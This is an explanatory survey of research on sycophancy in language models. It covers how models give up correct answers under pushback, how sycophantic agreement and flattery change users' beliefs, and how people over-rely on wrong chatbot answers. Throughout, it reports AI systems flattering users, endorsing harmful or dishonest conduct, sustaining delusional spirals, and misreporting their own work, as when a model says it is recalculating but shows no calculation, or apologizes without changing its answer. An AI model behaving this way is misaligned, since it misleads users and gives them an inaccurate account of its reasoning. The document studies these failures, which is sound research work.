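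The standard measure of capitulation has been the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge. In an early experiment called FlipFlop, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten models "Are you sure?" on seven tasks. Gupta and colleagues report that the models changed 46% of their answers, and Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Accuracy fell by much less than 46%, so many of the changed answers must have been wrong to begin with. Those models are long out of date, but researchers kept using the flip rate, and several papers from 2026 criticize it.

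*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduced a test called SycoLens. Each trial replays a question, an answer already given, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control omits only the user's line. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers when merely asked again, and an ordinary flip rate would count those changes as effects of the user's line. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer when merely asked again in up to 26% of cases on longer arithmetic problems.

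The researchers ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In part of the test, the model read 240 short moral stories and judged whether the narrator had done something wrong. Some user messages then asserted the opposite verdict, and others disputed the model's verdict without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the models changed their verdict than in the control.

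| Model | User fairly confidently asserts the opposite | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the sycophancy rankings under the two types of line were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01), although rankings within each type agreed closely (0.82 and 0.88). The model ranked most sycophantic would therefore differ between a benchmark that uses only "Are you sure?" and one that uses "I think it was wrong."

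Models also changed their verdicts far more often on stories that they found difficult. The effect of a user's line was nearly 40 points larger where a model's own repeated answers had been split than where they had all agreed. This is similar to what should happen under the updating rule, where a model gives way more easily when *p* is low. But even on stories where all 21 of Sonnet 5's earlier answers had agreed, it changed its verdict at a rate 17.5 points higher than in the control, and an unsupported opinion is a poor reason to change a verdict that consistent. A user's line did not sway Opus 5, even on the difficult stories. None of these verdicts count as right or wrong, so the stories can show how easily a model changes its verdict but not whether the change is an improvement.

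Small differences in a benchmark's wording can also change its result. SycEval, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues audited, sends objections of four strengths, from a bare objection to one with a made-up citation, either before or after the model answers. Its developers reported more sycophancy on maths problems when the objection came first (61.75% against 56.52%) and attributed the difference to timing. But at the two weakest strengths, only the early objection names an answer. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both the early and late objections, the order reversed in three of five tests on small open models, which followed the user 14 to 33 points less often when the objection came first. The other two tests, both on Qwen3-4B, did not show this reversal. Because SycEval's developers had tested commercial models, the audit shows that their comparison was flawed but cannot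 establish what a fair comparison would have found for those models.

In the same audit, moving an instruction to answer with a single letter from the objection to the original question raised capitulation by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 80% of its right answers when the objection included an instruction to reply with only a letter, compared with 60% when it could reply freely.

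### Recalculating or giving way

The Llama result suggests that a model needs room to write in order to defend a right answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this by limiting the length of the reply. Four small open models chose a letter for each multiple-choice question, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and could then write a reply before giving a final letter. The table gives some of the results, where *u* is the uptake rate and *c* is the capitulation rate.

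| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | *u* | *c* | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam (MMLU) | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, science questions (ARC) | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies greatly increased corrections and had much less effect on capitulation. Because the script challenged every answer, the change in accuracy is

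(1 − *p*)*u* − *pc*

which is positive only if *p* is below *u* / (*u* + *c*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%, and its first answers were 66% correct, so the challenges helped. For OLMo-2 on the science questions, the break-even point was 74% and its accuracy 77%, so they probably did slight harm, although the loss was too small to rule out chance. Indiscriminate challenges become riskier as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time gains from them only if its uptake rate is more than 19 times its capitulation rate.

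However, the models had to give their first answer immediately, so the reply to the challenge was their first chance to reason. Lee did not test them with the same chance to reason but no challenge. Much of the 43% may therefore come from reasoning, which a user could also get by asking for the steps in the first place.

SycoLens includes the missing control, which is to ask the model again without challenging its answer. In its arithmetic problems, a model follows two counters through a series of rounds and says whether one of them ends above a threshold. When merely asked again, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15% of its replies. After four of the six civil messages (three gave an opinion and three disputed the answer), it did so in 70 to 91%, so the challenge itself prompted the check. At least 85% of the recalculated replies ended with the right answer. After a mild dispute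 that named no answer, the model dropped its wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than its right ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently. When the user fairly confidently asserted the opposite, it changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case it had correctly followed the counters through 54 rounds. After the objection, it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. A flip rate counts both this error and Sonnet 4.6's corrections as changed answers.

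A written derivation can also make a model less likely to abandon an answer when a user disputes it. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with their own text. When the text contained the full, correct working, a challenge raised the share of answers the model abandoned by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 when it contained just the result. But a derivation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer, and the benefit of correct working was unclear on a new set of problems.

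### What changes when the user names an answer

A user who says "No, it was Max Bruch" gives no argument but names an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of the objection from that of the named answer in short factual questions. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then varied only the user's next message.

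| The user's next message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers given up (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the answer the user named. Objecting as well added little when that answer was right, and it made the model better at resisting a wrong one. In most cases where the model appeared to lose a right answer after the user named the right one, the loss was a scoring error. An objection alone mainly destabilized the model, which abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones.

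The pattern held for other models, for 27 everyday rewordings of the messages, and for errors that persisted when the question was asked again. Starting a fresh chat fixed none of these 81 errors, while naming the right answer fixed 75 to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Restarting can help when a conversation has become muddled, but it doesn't give the model a fact it lacks. In four models, a sentence retrieved from a reference document fixed 67 to 76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it did not.

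### Can an empty challenge repair a wrong answer?

Tran concludes that challenges with no new information make models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones, while Lee concludes that a challenge can be useful feedback when a model has room to reason. For challenges that name no answer, the rates they report are closer than these conclusions suggest.

| Source | Model | Type of question | Wrong answers put right | Right answers given up |
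|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Qwen3-4B, up to 1,024 tokens | Multiple choice | 43% | 14% |
| Lee | Qwen3-4B, up to 96 tokens | Multiple choice | 12% | 8% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, told to be concise | Multiple choice | 14% | 2% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, told to be concise | Multiple choice | 12% | 19% |
| Tran | Qwen2.5-7B, short answers | Trivia | 15% | 60% |

The four rows with short replies all have repair rates between 12 and 15%, and only the row with long replies stands out. Lee's other tests with 96-token replies gave rates from 3 to 22%, still well below the 43 to 50% that Qwen models reached with 1,024 tokens. Reply length therefore probably explains most of the disagreement.

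The type of question matters too. If a model replaced each of its wrong answers on a four-option test with another option at random, it would get a third of them right, so guessing could explain a repair rate of 12% but not the 43%. Trivia questions have no list to guess from, and a model can't reason its way to a name it never learned, though it can redo a sum. Tran also tested school maths problems, where "Try again" fixed 10% of stubborn errors and naming the right answer fixed 44%, but these had short answers too.

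None of these studies varied both the length of the reply and the type of question with the same model. The clearest evidence that a challenge without new information can repair errors comes from Sonnet 4.6's recalculations, which involved only one kind of arithmetic. The challenge gives the model a second attempt, which helps if the model can do better with more work. A user who only suspects an error could ask for the calculation step by step, which also invites a second attempt but puts less pressure on the model to give in. These experiments did not compare the two requests.

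### When the trace is right and the answer is wrong

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before their final answer, so a challenge might sway either or both. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B eight times in a row on 700 questions from each of three tests. The challenges included "Are you sure?", appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, in random order. A second copy of the model read each trace without the question and recorded the answer the trace reached. The researchers then looked at the first time each right answer turned wrong.

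On the two multiple-choice tests, the trace still reached the right answer in about half of these cases. With reasoning switched off, the written steps did so in only 13 to 15%. One question was about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and reached C, the correct answer, but then answered D. On school maths problems, where the answer is usually the last line of the working, the trace reached the right answer less often (32% of 25 cases).

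The traces were somewhat less clear than this suggests. When GPT-4o checked 100 of the mismatches, it found the same answer in 86 traces and no clear conclusion in 13.

The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but the counts behind the percentages are more reassuring. On the general-knowledge test, 67 right answers turned wrong with reasoning on, 34 of them despite a correct trace. With reasoning off, 179 turned wrong, 23 of them despite correct written steps. So reasoning added about 11 mismatches and removed more than 120 cases in which the steps did not support the right answer. Two other models show the same pattern as Qwen3-32B, but with only 9 to 21 cases per test.

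Having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace made matters worse. Of the answers this method was applied to on the general-knowledge test, it corrected 13% and changed 56% from right to wrong, apparently because a trace written under pressure also contains the user's wrong suggestion. For a user who can see the trace, a mismatch is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't show whether the trace or the answer is right.

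### Detailed arguments for wrong answers

Some users object at length but are wrong. A model that changes its answer in response to an argument is easier to excuse than one that does so after "Are you sure?", because it has been given something to assess, but a model that reasons well should find the flaw. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?* with 2,052 exam questions in 57 subjects. They first had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, a model answered the question and, if it was right, received the argument with no other sign of disagreement.

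Seven models, with their reasoning modes off, gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. Longer arguments were more persuasive for two models in the middle of this range, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but made no clear difference for the models hardest to persuade. The subject mattered much more than the length of the argument. Models gave up 21% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes, where a plausible case for another answer is easier to make and harder to refute.

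Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 points on average, and by nearly 19 for Qwen3.5-4B. Pasting in a model's reply from another chat may have a similar effect. Models that were hard to persuade also tended to be persuasive. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that had swayed the most models. These arguments, almost a quarter of which GPT-5.1 had written, raised one model's rate by a further 24 points.

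The experiment did not test correct arguments against wrong answers. Some of the models that gave way easily may also be easy to correct, but a model that accepts 97% of wrong arguments cannot be evaluating them very carefully.

### Apologizing without changing the answer

A model's tone doesn't reliably show whether it has changed its position. Alnasser and colleagues used Conversation Analysis, the study of how people take turns in conversation, to distinguish six types of challenge. A user can dispute a fact, the evidence for it, the model's competence or its agreement with established knowledge. When the model gives advice, the user can also dispute its right to give it or accuse it of causing harm. They put 2,310 scripted challenges to 14 models. For each reply, another model labelled how the challenged model handled the original claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the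 user and what support it offered.

| What happened to the claim | Share of 32,340 replies |
|---|---|
| Kept | 65.0% |
| Softened | 18.4% |
| Dropped | 15.1% |
| Replaced with another | 1.5% |

Models apologized to, praised or agreed with the user in 85% of replies, and openly resisted in only 2%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those replies left the claim unchanged. Lee found the same pattern in OLMo-2, which opened 80% of its long replies on the general exam with a concession but gave up only 20% of its right answers. A user who reads "You're right, I apologize" may well think the model has corrected its answer when it hasn't.

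The same type of challenge affected models differently. Disputing a fact made Sonnet 4.6 keep its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, and made a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model keep its claim 25 points less often. In health advice, 57% of replies referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, which neither gives in nor fully holds firm. The labels are more reliable for whether a model kept its claim than for how much it softened the claim. About 96% of first answers to factual questions were right, so keeping the claim was usually correct for those questions, but advice and explanations have no answer key to check against.

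### What resistance costs

Developers have a reason to train models to withstand pushback, since ordinary preference training can make models give in more often. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that capitulation in one model, OLMo-3-7B, rose from 12% to 32% after preference training. But a model trained to resist objections may also resist corrections.

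*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models gave up right answers under pressure and whether they used evidence to correct wrong ones, on four sets of questions. After a right answer, the user proposed a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model received a reference note with supporting evidence, either on its own or as the user's view. Training the models to keep right answers under pressure made them give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 they also made less use of at least one form of the evidence.

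In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking questions, the capitulation rate fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers the model corrected from evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. A model can capitulate less and still correct more of its wrong answers. On questions about little-known people and works, the same model capitulated 42 points less often and corrected about 10 points more. Training on both goals at once helped this model on three of the four sets of questions, but it helped Qwen3-8B on only one.

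Altering a model's internals has a similar drawback. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations, its capitulation rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change. Shapira and colleagues switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models largely kept their general abilities but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

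The trade-off may be weaker when a model can finish its reasoning. Lee found that an internal signal of whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would give up a right one, but only when replies were cut short. However, Lee tested the successful adjustment on answers given without any reasoning, so it is still unclear whether a model that can finish its reasoning would keep more of its corrections.

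Instructions have the same problem when the pressure comes from a group. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares six ways of making models less likely to follow scripted peers, including an instruction written to avoid the trade-off. On all three datasets, more resistance meant less receptivity. Models conformed most when they could not independently check the answer, and the paper recommends giving them a way to check it instead of another instruction to stand firm.

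## Why models agree with users and how agreement changes users' beliefs

Researchers often explain sycophancy as a loop between what people like to hear and how companies train models:

1. People rate replies that agree with them more highly.
2. Developers train models to write replies that people rate highly.
3. The models agree with users more often.
4. Users become surer of their views, trust the model more and come back to it.

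Developers can then use the returning users' ratings in the next round of training. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice:

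P(people prefer reply A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. However, no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

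A preference for agreement does little harm if the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used.

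| Dataset | Who chose the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreement with valid claims. But in Chatbot Arena, people strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Its voters were real users, so perhaps people want agreement more when the dispute is their own.

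### How training can magnify a preference

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a preference model to predict which of two replies people would choose. They then train the chat model to write replies that the preference model scores highly. This can magnify a small bias. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and a chat model that always chose the higher-scoring reply would agree every time.

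Real training balances many features at once, and its effects on sycophancy are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimized replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But the preference model selected less truthful replies than it did when it was also given a request for truthful answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reported that there was still no complete explanation of how people's choices lead to more sycophantic models.

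In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

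Users' approval affected both the update's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

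### Sycophancy from other sources

Models may be sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and replies, and preference training follows. The table shows scores on a test of how much models validate users in personal matters. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

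| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Yang and colleagues also tested opinions and pushback. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

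These results weaken the usual explanation but do not rule it out. The test in the table counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophancy, so some of the jump after instruction tuning may be ordinary politeness. Frontier models that had already had preference training also wrote many of the example replies, so human preferences could have entered through those replies.

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B capitulated far more often after preference training, which seems to conflict with this. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, OLMo's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. But OLMo was the only model whose score rose on all three tests, so the two studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes.

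Developers also use models instead of people to grade replies, and these models can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rules that emphasized each value or its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized the opposite. The difference was small even though they had picked 20 values likely to produce one. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

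Giving a model information about the user can also make it more agreeable, without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of those that signalled the most openness.

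### Agreeing with the person

Most experiments on sycophancy concern claims that a model can check, such as whether Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's conduct, perspective or self-image. This can occur even when the model disagrees with the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you," the model contradicts the user but still tells them what they may want to hear.

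Social sycophancy is also different from kindness. Suppose a user missed a friend's birthday because of tiredness and thinks the friend is overreacting. A kind reply might sympathize with the tiredness and suggest an apology. A sycophantic one would praise the user for putting their own needs first.

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models. For about 3,000 requests for personal advice, the researchers compared the models' replies with top-voted Reddit answers and professional advice columns.

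Press reports differ on the main result. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* states that models were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm the user, while The Decoder correctly gives the gaps in percentage points. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people responding to advice requests endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of clear verdicts, and the models did so in 77.2 to 94.3%. The models' average is about 87%, 48 points above people's rate and more than twice as high. A rate 49% higher than people's would be only 58%. The article's main text doesn't explain how the 49% was calculated, but the figures for its three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47) average to about that.

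The rates leave out every reply without a clear verdict, which was most of them. If we count all the replies to the advice requests, the gap looks different:

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorses the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declines to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Gives no clear verdict | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the more striking difference is that they rarely criticized anyone. The people in this comparison may be unusually blunt, since Reddit voters and newspaper readers can reward a harsh answer that a friend would soften.

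One of the other two sets of messages consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the top answer was that the writer had. Models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The last set described harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models endorsed 47% of these on average, with rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

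The writer was in the wrong in all of the Reddit posts, so a model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues also used a fairer test, in which they retold a dispute from the other person's side and checked whether the model cleared both people of blame.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

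The table shows how much the approving replies changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving ones. Willingness to repair includes willingness to apologize, try to improve the situation and change one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
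| Imagined dispute, "human" or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Participants also rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. This supports the last step of the loop, although the researchers did not check whether participants came back.

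A friendly tone didn't significantly change people's judgements of the dispute, which suggests that the harm comes from the endorsement rather than the warmth. Participants trusted the reply less when told that an AI rather than a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design. More certainty also does not always mean more error, because the researchers chose ambiguous types of conflict for the live chats and some participants may well have been right.

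People may have trouble noticing that a chatbot is flattering them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves on desirable traits. Participants regarded these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where participants were told their adviser was either a human or an AI, the adviser's approval affected people more if they considered the adviser objective.

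### When agreement is appropriate

Users are often right, and a model that disputes valid claims is less useful and more annoying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist users can also make them reject good corrections.

Support has value too. Someone who has just lost a job may need sympathy before they can think about what went wrong, and a person with good judgement but little confidence may need to hear that their plan is sound. Tone had no clear effect on people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, so developers may be able to keep a warm tone while reducing unearned endorsement.

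In a personal dispute, a model usually has only one side's account, so a firm verdict for or against the user may be premature. It could ask what the other person would say. In the live chats, the approving chatbot suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving one suggested it much more often. Users can ask for that perspective themselves, although these experiments didn't test whether that helps.

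### Counting an echo as a second opinion

Even appropriate agreement can mislead a user who gives it too much weight. Suppose someone starts with no opinion and finds evidence that favours a belief by 3 to 1. They should be 75% sure. They then tell a model what they think, and it agrees. If they treat this as independent evidence that favours the belief by 4 to 1, the odds become

3 × 4 = 12 to 1

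and they are now 12/13, or 92%, sure. But the model may only have repeated their own view. Its agreement is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely to agree with a true belief than with a false one:

new odds = old odds × P(model agrees | belief is true) / P(model agrees | belief is false)

| How often the model agrees with true beliefs | With false beliefs | What its agreement is worth | How sure the user should be |
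|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | About 1.6 to 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | Nothing | 75% |

When an agreeable model disagrees, its response is stronger evidence than when it agrees. The model in the middle row disagrees with 5% of true beliefs and 40% of false ones, so it is eight times as likely to object to a false belief as to a true one. After an objection, the user's confidence should fall from 75% to 27%.

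Even when a model isn't sycophantic, its agreement can lead a user to count the same evidence twice. This happens when the model reasonably treats the user's opinion as evidence and agrees because of it, and the user then takes that agreement as further support. Asking again adds little unless the user starts a fresh chat and leaves their opinion out. If the model offers a new fact or argument, the user can also check it on its merits, whatever the model's reason for agreeing.

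### Delusional spirals

In the most extreme cases, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over many messages, which researchers and journalists call a delusional spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from 19 people. The researchers recruited volunteers through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth, and journalists referred some of the others. The call for volunteers mentioned that chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, so it probably attracted people who believed one had harmed them.

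The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, eight that were not in English, and others that were hard to process. Their sample therefore can't show how common such spirals are. Without a comparison group, it also can't show whether the chatbot caused a delusion or the person would have developed it anyway. The events themselves are better supported, because journalists had investigated and corroborated some of them.

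*DelusionEval* (2026) tested whether newer chatbots behave in similar ways. It cut transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 589 conversation histories and had the newer models write the next reply to each. The models still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. Because the histories came from conversations that had already gone wrong, the test shows that newer models can keep a spiral going, which is easier than starting one.

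Most people's use of chatbots falls somewhere between these cases and a single conversation about a quarrel, and researchers know little about its lasting effects. Cheng and colleagues questioned their participants right after one reply or one chat. A person who feels surer at first may change their mind after talking to a friend, or may return to the chatbot every week and grow surer each time.

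## Relying on answers that are wrong

A model can mislead a user without flattering them if it gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. In the price example, where the right answer is 96, a shopper over-relies by accepting the model's answer of 100 and under-relies by insisting on 100 when the model answers 96.

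| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

If users challenge every answer they reject, their over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers they accept (1 − *d*), and their under-reliance rate is the share of right answers they challenge (*f*). Neither rate means much alone, because a user can reduce over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything and under-reliance to zero by accepting everything.

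### Use, trust and reliance

People can use a model often without over-relying on it. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day and checks the important answers may be safer than someone who asks one question about a drug dose and believes a wrong reply. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action that researchers can observe. For example, a user in a hurry may accept an answer they don't trust.

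*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that, of its 199 participants, those who used chatbots more often both trusted them more and knew more about them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with more trust did worse, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

A harder case is a user who accepts every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time. This user has the worst possible over-reliance rate, 100%, but goes wrong on only one answer in a hundred. Compare a user who catches 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. For every wrong answer caught, this user rejects about eight right ones:

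(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.6) = 0.0495 / 0.006 ≈ 8

If rejecting an answer only means taking a second look, it may be worth doing to catch a wrong drug dose, but probably not to catch a wrong film date. Accepting every answer can therefore be sensible, depending on how much harm an error would do, how much effort a check takes and why the user believes the model is right 99% of the time. But a model with that average can still be right only 70% of the time on a particular topic, and a user who never checks won't find out.

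### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people follow a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They recorded their hypotheses in advance (preregistration), then ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, like the 100 in the price example. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, shown beside the puzzles, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

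In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, and a third of them had no chatbot. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

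The last two rows include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, versus 65% without it), and their confidence did not clearly fall when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer the remaining 7.1% of the time.

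The 73.2% overstates the harm, because people without the chatbot also got 54% of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people already tend to give, so many who accepted it would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure is the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points.

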